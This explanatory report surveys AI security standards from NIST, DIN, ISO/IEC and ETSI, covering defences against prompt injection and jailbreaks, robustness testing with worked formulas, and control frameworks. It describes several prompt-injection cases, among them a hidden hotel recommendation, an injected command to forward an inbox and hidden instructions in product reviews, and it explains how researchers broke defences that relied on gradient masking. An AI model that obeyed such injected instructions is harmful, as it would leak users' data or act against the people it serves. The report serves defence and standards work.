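If someone asks a developer to remove their data from a trained model, the developer can retrain the model without it. Other methods of "machine unlearning" adjust the existing parameters instead, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees.

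### Training, filtering and system design against prompt injection

Developers can train a language model to rank its sources of instructions, so that it puts the developer's instructions above the user's and ignores commands in a web page. They can also wrap untrusted text in tags and instruct the model not to obey anything inside them. In the hotel website example, the assistant should then treat the hidden instruction to recommend the hotel as part of the page's content. The model still receives everything as one stream of text, so neither measure strictly separates instructions from data.

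A filter is often a second model that checks inputs or outputs and stops the interaction if it detects an attack. Attackers can target the filter too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. If each misses one attack in ten, one in a hundred succeeds when their failures are independent, but one in ten still succeeds when they miss the same attacks.

Other methods change the input. The system can paraphrase a prompt before it reaches the model, or make several randomly altered copies and combine the answers. Ten copies require ten queries, and the answers may get worse. Companies can also log use, ban attackers, and withhold details that help attackers optimise their prompts, such as the probabilities of the model's words, but legitimate users lose those details too.

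Because these measures offer only partial protection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. An email assistant could use one model that reads incoming messages but cannot send mail, and another that sends mail but cannot see those messages. The first would pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a date and a meeting place, so an injected command to forward the whole inbox would not reach the second directly. The assistant would also be less useful, since it could no longer act on a colleague's legitimate request to forward a document.

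Jailbreaks require other defences, because the attacker is the user. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but the model may then generalise less well and get worse at recognising harmful content. They can also try to make a trained model unlearn such material, though researchers have extracted supposedly unlearned data.

### Trade-offs and theoretical limits

Vassilev and colleagues use a hypothetical graph of accuracy against adversarial robustness to explain how an organisation might choose between defences. Suppose detector A correctly classifies 95% of ordinary images and 40% of attacked images, detector B 90% and 60%, and detector C 88% and 55%. There is no reason to choose C, because B is better on both measures. Choosing between A and B is harder, because each is better on one measure. If no other design beats either of them on both, they lie on the Pareto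 front, where improving one property reduces the other.

If all errors were equally bad, B would be the better choice only if attackers had altered more than a fifth of the images. That share seems unrealistically high for a car, but the average error rate is a poor guide because an attacker can choose the situation in which an error does the most harm. NIST leaves the decision to the organisation.

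Robustness is in tension with accuracy, but it can also come at the expense of fairness or explainability, and privacy can come at the expense of fairness. Vassilev's NIST slides call it "impossible" to maximise all the properties at once, while the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues says only that it "may not be possible".

Some limits are mathematical. One proof shows that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so a developer can't avoid the problem by adding a detector. Another shows that no method can always detect inputs unlike the training data if they overlap with normal inputs. Similarly, backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data without further assumptions. For example, a model can learn to associate snow with a certain road sign in the same way that it learns to respond to a white square added by an attacker.

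Vassilev concludes in the slides that such results make security "intractable", but this seems too strong. The proof about backdoors applies only if defenders assume nothing about the attack. The same researchers showed that if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, defenders can find and remove the examples that cause it. That assumption may be false for a particular attack, but the result shows that a theoretical limit does not make every practical defence useless.

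### Why defences look better than they are

The people who design a defence are usually the first to test it, and they use existing attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and adapt. Gradient masking is an example. Many white-box attacks use the gradient, which shows how each part of the input affects the model's error. Some defences added a step that made the gradient useless, so the standard attacks failed and the models looked robust, although they were as vulnerable as before. Researchers then broke several of these defences by replacing that step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient.

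One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another circumvented 13 defences with attacks adapted to each. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want designers to try to break their own defences, but acknowledge that doing so is difficult and slow. They also want designers to measure accuracy, robustness and other properties together. Papers on defences often use different assumptions and methods, so their results cannot be compared.

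Language models have the same problem. Public benchmarks such as HarmBench test models with harmful requests, and AgentDojo tests whether text returned by a tool can hijack an agent. These tests may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could do, and their results go out of date when new attacks appear or the model improves. Even so, the evaluations that Vassilev and colleagues cited in March 2025 found that leading models were still highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection, despite the growing number of proposed defences.

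### From attack names to security controls

NIST is linking its taxonomy to SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard, such as restricting access or recording events, and an overlay is a set of controls adapted to particular circumstances. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI.

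The NIST (2026) outline matches attacks from the 2025 taxonomy with controls and adds guidance on applying those controls to AI. It assumes the organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme and has the standard set of controls for "moderate impact" systems in place. One use case is a model that predicts machine failures from sensor data and learns from the maintenance the machines turn out to need.

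An intruder who takes over an account with broad access to this system could falsify the maintenance records, which is data poisoning (NISTAML.013), or replace the model, which is model poisoning (NISTAML.011). The outline lists both attacks under control AC-06, "least privilege", which has the organisation authorise only the minimum access that each person, service and training pipeline needs. The outline suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that makes predictions and the monitoring software, each limited to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. An intruder who steals the prediction service's password could then use the model but not overwrite it.

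This control can't stop a technician from entering false records if entering records is part of the job. It also offers little protection in the outline's other use case, a model that screens job applications, because any applicant can submit a CV designed to mislead the model.

The controls are less closely connected to the taxonomy for evasion. The outline lists evasion under four of its worked examples: analysing the effects of configuration changes, modelling threats, setting quality metrics and reusing information about past threats. None mentions adversarial training. The quality metrics come closest, since an organisation can set a minimum level of resilience and is not expected to deploy a model that falls short. But the suggested benchmark is resilience against "known attack types", and NIST's taxonomy report warns about this kind of test.

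The outline also has gaps. None of the worked examples refers to the numbers for backdoors. The example on denial-of-service protection refers to model extraction, although energy-latency attacks seem a closer match. NIST describes the examples as illustrative and the list of controls as incomplete. A longer list of candidate controls includes differential privacy, provenance and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system.

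The worked examples add explanations to the controls but don't change what they require. One also suggests when to scan for vulnerabilities, such as after a significant change to the model. NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the introductory volume, IR 8605, and the predictive AI overlay, IR 8605A, by the end of June 2026. It seems to have missed that date. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and lists nothing newer than the January outline. The final versions are due in 2027 if resources allow.

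The page's title uses the new name of the project, COSIS, which was formerly called COSAiS and still covers the same subject. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. NIST's earlier documents keep their original wording.

### The Cyber AI Profile

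The overlays cover individual controls, while NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) helps a whole organisation set priorities. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025. It follows the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, from governance to recovery after an incident.

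The profile has a wider scope than the attack taxonomy. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes its three overlapping focus areas. One, "Secure", covers the risks of bringing AI into an organisation, such as using it to balance loads on a power grid. The profile also covers the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

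The profile gives each outcome a priority. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that priority 1 marks an activity as particularly important for reducing risk where AI and cybersecurity meet. Goodwin expects the profile to help companies show customers, investors and regulators that their security is mature. Goodwin's example is financial firms in New York, whose regulator recommended controls for AI risks in 2024 under its existing cybersecurity rules.

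NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), and held working sessions in the spring to revise the draft. It had planned to release an initial public draft, the next formal stage, during 2026. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Work on AI agents

Vassilev's 2025 slides mention a collaboration with OWASP, a software security non-profit, on threats to agents and ways to reduce them. The slides list CaMeL, a defence proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, as an example under the heading of filtering inputs.

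NIST also plans to publish overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems together as IR 8605D. Designers of multi-agent systems have to decide which instructions one agent may give another. If an agent that reads web pages can instruct one that can send files, an injected instruction may reach the second agent even though the attacker has no direct access to it.

NIST plans to release IR 8605D last, and the project page lists no draft of it. However, the outline for predictive AI already applies least privilege to agents, so an organisation can give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs. This limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but an agent that needs to read private emails and send replies could still leak those emails.

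## How do DIN and ISO/IEC define and measure robustness?

NIST's taxonomy names attacks and defences, but developers still have to measure how well a particular model withstands disturbances. Two series of documents address this. DIN SPEC 92001 is a German risk management procedure for AI modules, which are software modules that contain AI algorithms. ISO/IEC 24029 covers test methods for neural networks, which most image recognition systems use. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function to it.

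### The DIN SPEC 92001 series

Stephan Hinze, managing director of neurocat, initiated both parts discussed here. According to DIN's *Ensuring AI quality*, the consortium took eight months to complete Part 1. Its members included Bosch, Microsoft's German subsidiary, the forklift maker STILL, the testing company TÜV Süd Auto Service and several universities. Part 2 took 18 months, according to DIN's *Robust AI*, which lists 20 participants, far more than the minimum of three. The list includes one think tank but no trade union or consumer organisation. Both parts are free to download.

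Part 1 provides a "quality metamodel", a scheme for sorting quality requirements under three pillars: functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. DIN's contents list also shows a division into environment, platform, data and model, and another by life-cycle stage. For example, a rule that training pictures must include dirty road signs would fall under robustness, data and the development stage.

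Part 1 also divides AI modules into high-risk and low-risk. A module is high-risk if its use has any bearing on safety, security, privacy or ethics. DIN gives the automatic classification of text and images as an example of low risk, but an image classifier would be high-risk in a car. DIN's summary is unclear about what a high-risk label requires, but it seems to mean that developers may not deviate from some requirements and must justify deviating from others.

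In its account of Part 1, DIN still announces Part 2 under the title "Quality Requirements", but the Part 2 published in December 2020 covers only robustness. The AI Standards Hub's *DIN German Institute for Standardization* also lists a Part 3 on explainability. DIN's catalogue lists Part 2 as current, and it reaches the six-year limit for a DIN SPEC in December 2026.

### DIN's two kinds of robustness

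Part 2 separates adversarial robustness from corruption robustness. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), adversarial robustness concerns attacks with deliberately crafted inputs, and corruption robustness concerns differences between development data and the data a module meets in use. Corruption robustness includes "spatial robustness", the ability to handle shifted or rotated images.

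The abstract in the OECD's *DIN SPEC 92001-2* entry ties adversarial robustness more narrowly to "mathematically optimized perturbations". The phishing attackers in NIST's report cropped and blurred their pictures on purpose, but apparently without optimisation. Such pictures would be neither optimised attacks nor natural noise, so a developer who followed the abstract literally might not test for them.

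The procedure has the same five steps for both kinds of robustness. For a classifier that reads stop signs, a carmaker might go through them as follows:

1. *Scope, context and criteria.* The carmaker decides where the classifier has to work, for example in daylight and rain at up to 50 metres, and how many missed signs it would accept.
2. *Threat model analysis.* Its engineers list what could go wrong. For attacks, they ask who might alter a sign and what that person would know about the model. For corruption, they consider dirt, low sun or a worn lens.
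3. *Likelihood and impact analysis.* They estimate how often each problem would occur and how much harm it would do.
4. *Robustness evaluation.* They measure how the classifier performs under these conditions. DIN envisages digital, simulated and physical tests, which could mean edited photographs, a driving simulator and real signs on a test track.
5. *Mitigation.* They reduce the risks that turned out to be too high, for instance through adversarial training or more pictures of dirty signs.

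The third step is "Impact Analysis" in DIN's short account but "Likelihood & Impact Analysis" in DIN's contents list. For attacks, likelihood is the harder of the two to estimate, because NIST's taxonomy contains no estimates to start from and a carmaker's own records are little help with an attack that nobody has tried yet. For corruption, engineers can start from weather records and test drives.

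Part 2 has 53 technical requirements, sorted by priority. The clause on evaluating adversarial robustness takes up about two pages, and the one on the likelihood and impact of attacks takes up about five. The specification is therefore probably more useful for deciding which attacks matter than for running robustness tests.

### ISO/IEC's definition

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to test robustness. Its first document, the technical report TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021), defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing equally well "under any circumstances". No system can do this literally, so developers first have to choose which circumstances to cover.

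ISO/IEC's report describes a workflow in which developers state their robustness goals, plan the tests in a written protocol, run them, analyse the outcomes, interpret the results and decide whether they have met the goals. If not, they return to whichever step was deficient. The report's example of a bad goal is robustness to inputs "dissimilar" to the training data, which is too broad because a network may perform well on unusual inputs from its own domain and fail completely on inputs from another. The corrected version limits the goal to inputs from the same domain and refers to a list of metrics. This is still vague, since it has no pass mark and doesn't specify how dissimilar the inputs may be. Engineers could test a more specific goal, such as that rain at a stated rate must not make the classifier miss more than two additional stop signs in a hundred.

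The definition has also changed between documents. Wang and colleagues note that the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 replaced "ability" with "degree", which implies something measurable. That standard classifies robustness as part of reliability, while two other ISO/IEC documents do the reverse. A supplier who promises "reliability" in a contract may therefore have promised more or less than the customer thinks.

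In December 2023 the European bodies adopted the technical report unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). *Lost in Vagueness* calls it "highly generic" and reports that, as of November 2025, it was still the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted. The article argues that tests should depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, protection against attack is crucial for a self-driving car but perhaps irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. The article proposes more specific standards for each field and a repository of test methods that providers can keep up to date. This seems sensible, but somebody would have to check the methods that providers submit, since providers benefit from easy tests.

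### Statistical and empirical tests

TR 24029-1 sorts methods into statistical, formal and empirical, and calls for developers to combine them. In a statistical test, developers measure performance on a reference dataset and again on data that represent the changed circumstances. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear weather and 920 of 1,000 in fog. Its recall, the share of real pedestrians it finds, has dropped from 95% to 92%, and the threshold determines whether that is acceptable.

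TR 24029-1 includes both overall accuracy and the average of per-class accuracies, and notes that the overall figure can mislead when some classes are rare. For example, suppose a test set has 900 speed-limit signs and 100 stop signs. A classifier that gets 98% of the speed-limit signs and 50% of the stop signs right has an overall accuracy of 93.2%. The average of its per-class accuracies is 74%, which is a better warning of the poor performance on stop signs.

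The use of the system also determines which errors matter. *Lost in Vagueness* gives the example of a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. A shop that wants to catch shoplifters may accept some false alarms. A pedestrian detector needs high recall, but a car that often brakes when nobody is there is also dangerous.

A planned third document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), would turn much of this advice on statistical methods into requirements. Under the draft, developers must set and justify thresholds before the assessment, so they can't choose a pass mark that fits their results. They must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as rain at night. ISO/IEC's catalogue lists the draft as under development and the vote on it as closed.

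Under one of the draft's rules, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold, even if it performs poorly overall. If the threshold is three percentage points, a detector that falls from 95% to 91% in fog fails, but one that falls from 70% to 68% passes, although it misses far more pedestrians. Developers would need to set a separate minimum for performance in fog.

Another method in the draft estimates the probability that a disturbance changes the system's output, and the system passes if this probability is low enough. This test makes sense for sensor noise, but an attacker would search for the rare disturbance that makes the classifier misread a stop sign.

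The draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness is only two sentences long. Under it, developers can set a maximum change to the input and measure how often the model misclassifies the altered inputs. The draft's examples of attacks include the "fast gradient sign method", which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error, and "projected gradient descent", which takes many small steps within the limit. The clause doesn't require testers to adapt the attack to the model's defences. A model with gradient masking, which hides the direction these attacks rely on, could therefore score well without being secure.

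Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. They include field trials, in which people use the system in the situations it is meant for. For example, engineers might drive a car through a city for a month and judge whether it was right to brake each time it did. The results are not always reproducible, because another team might judge differently. But the drive may reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a dataset. An annex lists disturbances to pictures and sound, from blur and vibration to ultrasound attacks on microphones.

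No test can cover every input. ISO/IEC 24029-2, the series' standard on formal methods, gives the number of possible colour images with n pixels as at most 256³ⁿ. For a small image of 224 by 224 pixels, this number has more than 362,000 digits. A classifier that passes a million tests may still misclassify an untested image.

### A mathematical definition

Researchers therefore define adversarial robustness as a statement about all inputs near a given one. A classifier f is robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

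f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The prediction has to stay the same for every altered input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. There are several ways to measure this distance. The maximum distance is the largest change to any single value in the picture. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many tiny changes can add up to a large distance. An ε is only meaningful if the developer also states which distance it refers to.

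The closest term to "robustness" in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) is "stability", the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. Stability isn't enough by itself, because a detector that labels every picture "background" is perfectly stable but never finds a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually measure the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which its output is stable within ε.

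The definition is easy to check for a model that only adds up weighted inputs. Its score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and it answers "stop sign" if s is above zero. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. Changing xᵢ by this amount moves the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, so all the changes together move it by at most

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The attacker reaches this limit by lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one. With weights 2, −1 and 0.5, the absolute values add up to 3.5. If ε is 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.35. A score of 0.4 is therefore safe, since it stays at 0.05 or above, but a score of 0.3 is not.

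The same formula shows why attacks affect a model so much more than random noise does. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Suppose that values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and every value changes by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in a normal image file. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change, the score moves by about 4.5. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.01. The attack moves the score nearly 400 times as far as random noise of the same size, so a model can do very well in noise tests and still be easy to attack.

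### How formal methods prove stability

A single sum isn't enough to check a real network, which has many layers. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a certain property. Engineers describe the network as a mathematical function, state the property they want and run a tool that looks for a proof. The tool may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or fail to reach a result.

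Most current networks are "piecewise linear". In a common design, a unit passes on its weighted sum if the sum is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a weighted sum like the one above. But a hundred units allow about 10³⁰ on-off combinations, and large networks have millions of units. A solver can rule out many combinations without checking each one, but the work may still grow too fast as networks get larger.

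Abstract interpretation reduces computation by calculating with ranges. If a pixel can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the tool works out the range of every unit in the next layer, and so on to the output. This can lose information. Suppose two units both pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.5, so it is always 0.5. A tool that only stores ranges doesn't record that the two units are equal, so it calculates that the score lies between −0.5 and 1.5. It can't rule out a negative score and reports no result, although the network is stable. A more precise tool would keep track of the connection between the units, but that takes more computation.

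Formal methods and attacks therefore give different information, as Wang and colleagues explain. A proof shows that no change up to a given size ε alters the answer, while a successful attack shows that at least one such change does. Suppose a tool proves 600 of 1,000 test images stable within ε, and the best available attack fails on 750. The true share of stable images is then between 60% and 75%. When a supplier quotes a single figure for robustness, a buyer should ask whether it comes from a proof or an attack.

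ISO/IEC 24029-2 distinguishes local properties from global ones. A local property concerns one example, such as whether a model still classifies a particular picture of a car as a "car" when it is rotated by up to five degrees. A proof of this property applies only to that picture. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Engineers can state one fairly easily if the inputs are meaningful quantities, like the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Stating one for camera images is much harder, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are realistic pictures of a street.

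A developer who uses a stability criterion must define the inputs and outputs that it covers. Two networks can be compared fairly only if they perform the same task on the same domain and the criterion proves the same thing for both. The standard also has three other properties:

- *Sensitivity* is how much the output varies when the inputs change, and suits networks that predict a quantity. A note in the standard states that a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its output when the change is informative, which looks like a mistake for "more likely".
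- *Relevance* is how much each input contributes to the output. Developers can use it to check whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels and not, say, by the road. Experts may disagree about the result, and the standard suggests a vote as one way to settle this.
- *Reachability* concerns a whole sequence of actions. Engineers might try to prove that a collision-avoidance network never steers an aircraft into a collision. They need a model of how the surroundings respond, so the proof is only as good as that model.

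The available tools depend on the type of network. ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the parts of its input to each other, the most challenging part to verify. Language models are usually transformers, so these proofs are hardest for the systems that are open to prompt injection. The definition also fits language models badly. For text, ε could be the number of words an attacker may replace, but hidden instructions in a web page add whole new sentences. Verification is still an active research field, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a contest for verification tools.

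A proof can also become invalid when developers quantise the network or move it to hardware that adds numbers in a different order, because the rounding errors change. The draft on statistical methods recommends checking that the network still meets its thresholds after such a change.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network, which makes it usable for larger models. The developers make many copies of an image and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network classifies all the copies, and the most frequent answer becomes the prediction. Let pA be the probability of the most frequent class and pB that of the runner-up. The prediction then stays the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of

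R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into z. For example, 99% of the area lies below z = 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the network still receives many of the same noisy images as before, so its votes can't change abruptly. In the worst case, the leading class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). R is the distance at which these two probabilities become equal.

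With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the result is

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

If an attacker moves the image by a distance of 1, the leading class may drop from 99% of the votes to 63%, but it still wins. At a distance of 1.16, the vote could be tied.

The developers can only estimate pA from a sample. To be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, they would need 688 noisy copies that all get the same label. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, R would rise only to about 1.9. A larger σ also increases R, but with σ = 0.5 the typical noise is already half the difference between black and white. More noise makes the pictures harder to recognise, so the network loses accuracy. A car would also have to classify hundreds of copies of each camera frame while driving.

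### Stickers, weather and rotated objects

The radius of 1.16 is a distance for the whole image, in which each value lies between 0 and 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by at most 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. This is about three-quarters of a grey level, which nobody would see. The attacker can also concentrate the change on a few pixels, but the distance for the whole image still cannot exceed 1.16.

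| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | Euclidean distance | Within R = 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by 0.5 in all three colours | 0.87 | Yes |
| The whole image gets one grey level brighter | 1.52 | No |
| A black edge on white, 50 pixels high, moves by one pixel | 12.2 | No |
| A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels changes every value it covers by 0.5 | 17.3 | No |

The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the sticker, although the sticker covers less than 1% of the picture. It doesn't even apply to a slight change in the light. The classifier may well classify the picture correctly in both cases, and most classifiers probably do so when the brightness changes by one grey level, but the number doesn't prove it.

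Engineers can get more useful proofs by choosing a different set of changes. For stickers, they could allow any change within a single patch of 20 by 20 pixels. The proof would have to cover all 42,025 positions of the patch and every pattern it might show. It would still apply only to stickers that fit within the patch, and a sticker takes up more of the picture as the car approaches.

For weather, they could describe fog by a formula with one variable, its density, and try to prove that the classifier recognises a given sign up to a certain density. The formula allows far fewer changes to the image than all possible changes to its 150,528 values. But the proof would only cover fog that follows the formula, and real fog can be patchy or reflect the headlights. They would still need to test in real fog to find out whether the formula is good enough.

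Rotation has a similar problem. The five-degree property in ISO/IEC 24029-2 concerns rotating a flat picture, as when a camera tilts. A proof of it covers every angle in between, whereas testing covers one angle at a time. However, a truck turning at a junction brings a side into view that was not in the original picture. Rotating the picture cannot produce that view, so engineers would need photographs of the other side or a three-dimensional model of the truck.

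## What do ETSI and the ITU ask of a secure AI system?

ETSI's European Standard EN 304 223 divides the work of securing an AI system, from staff training to the deletion of old records, among the companies that build the system, run it and supply its data. The documents from DIN and ISO/IEC help engineers measure a model's robustness, but EN 304 223 contains no such measurements. The ITU is preparing requirements too, but at the start of December 2026 it had not approved any of its three main drafts.

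### From a British code to a European Standard

ETSI began its work on securing AI in 2019 with an industry group. A new technical committee first met in December 2023 and took over the group's programme. Cadzow (2025), who chairs the committee, counted 16 publications and six active projects by May 2025.

The baseline requirements came from the British government, which consulted internationally in 2024 on a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity. It also commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos. The guide describes the code as the intended basis for ETSI's TS 104 223. The enquiry and vote that turned this specification into EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025.

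techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) also names guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies as a source. It reports that the British government will now update its code to match the standard. The standard still contains a trace of its origin. To explain why it has a category for end-users, it refers to "the voluntary Code", but the text doesn't explain which code that is.

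### The five roles

Suppose a furniture retailer pays an AI company for access to a language model and uses it to answer customers' questions. ETSI calls the AI company a Developer because it created the model, and the retailer a System Operator because it builds the model into its own services. If the retailer fine-tunes the model on old customer chats, it also becomes a Developer, since the term includes anyone who adapts a model.

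A Data Custodian controls access to the data and keeps it accurate. The retailer has this role for its order database. Customers and employees who use the chatbot are End-users. ETSI presumably intends Affected Entities to mean people and technologies that don't use the system but are affected by it, such as a courier whom the chatbot sends to the wrong address. However, its definition describes them as "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, which looks like a mistake.

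The standard links two of these roles to the EU's AI Act. Developers can be "providers" under the Act, and System Operators can be "deployers". Following the standard does not by itself show compliance with the Act, because EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard.

### "Shall" and "should"

In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The principle on testing includes a requirement that "System Operators shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed" and a recommendation that they "should use independent security testers". A retailer therefore can't claim to conform if it skips the test, but it can if its own web team does the testing.

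EN 304 223 has 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles. Of these provisions, 49 contain a "shall", and four of those also contain a "should". The other 23 contain only "should".

| Phase | Principle | Mainly addressed to | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats | Developers, Operators, Custodians | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Developers, Operators | 8 | 1 |
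| Design | 3. Threats and risks | Developers, Operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | Developers, Operators | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Protection of assets | Developers, Operators, Custodians | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | Developers, Operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | Developers, Operators, Custodians | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | Developers | 3 | 3 |
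| Development | 9. Testing | Developers, Operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | Mostly Operators | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates | Developers, Operators | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | Developers, Operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | Developers, Operators | 2 | 0 |

The requirements are concentrated in areas familiar from ordinary cybersecurity. Of the 12 provisions on infrastructure and the supply chain, 11 are requirements. Only four of the 15 provisions on human oversight, testing and monitoring are requirements, although these activities are the most likely to reveal that an attack on the model works.

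### What each phase involves

In the design phase, organisations must include AI security in staff training and adapt the training to each person's job. Before they decide to create a system, Developers and Operators must document the problem it is meant to solve, the security risks and how they will reduce them. They must assess outside components and suppliers. They may give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems, so a chatbot that answers questions about delivery dates should be able to read the order database but not change it. NIST's "least privilege" control is the same idea.

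ETSI's most demanding design requirement by far is that Developers and Operators design and implement AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No current language model would meet this requirement if it were read literally, since Vassilev and colleagues found in NIST's report that leading models were still highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. ETSI also acknowledges, under another principle, that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. An assessor will probably have to read the requirement as a duty to take reasonable measures.

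The provisions on human oversight are mostly recommendations, such as making the system's outputs easy for people to assess. Oversight becomes a requirement only where a company relies on it to control a risk. If the furniture retailer's risk assessment assumes that an employee approves every refund above €200, somebody must build and maintain a function that withholds the payment until the employee approves it.

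During development, companies must keep an inventory of their models, data and other assets and control who can change them. They must clean data and inputs, and do so again when they revise the model in response to user feedback. Developers who offer a model over the internet must protect it against attacks by that route. ETSI's example is limiting how fast customers can send queries, which makes the model harder to copy. Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. Such a plan is of little use unless they can restore a "known good state", but this ability is only recommended.

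One provision in this phase requires End-users, along with the companies, to protect sensitive data such as training or test data. The definition of End-users includes consumers, so this duty technically applies to the retailer's customers. It makes more sense for employees, who may have access to such data.

Developers must document where they got public training data because, according to ETSI, they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, "if at all". They should at least record the web address and time of each download. If someone bought an expired domain in March and replaced its pictures, a Developer could use these records to check whether it had downloaded anything from the domain after that. The name of the dataset would not be enough. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that others can detect tampering.

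After deployment, the Operator must explain to users how it uses and stores their data, including whether employees read it or a Developer retrains the model on it. It must also describe the system's limits and likely failures. Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have a plan for cases where they can't. Such cases may be common, because a jailbreak doesn't usually come from a faulty line of code that someone can correct. Developers are encouraged, but not required, to treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

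At the end of a system's life, the company must involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration. Similarly, a company that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model must "securely dispose of these assets". A company that only shares ownership would presumably want to keep its copy, so the wording seems too broad.

### A customer-service model under four principles

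Suppose the retailer's chatbot can look up orders, read product reviews and issue refunds. Under Principle 3, the retailer must analyse the threats to this system. The analysis should cover attacks specific to AI, and the standard's examples are data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from the model's answers.

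Other attacks are probably more urgent for the retailer. A customer could invent a story that persuades the model to refund a sofa without a return. A product review could contain hidden instructions, which would be indirect prompt injection. The introduction to ETSI's standard mentions indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. For more on attacks, the standard refers readers to the 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which is no longer current.

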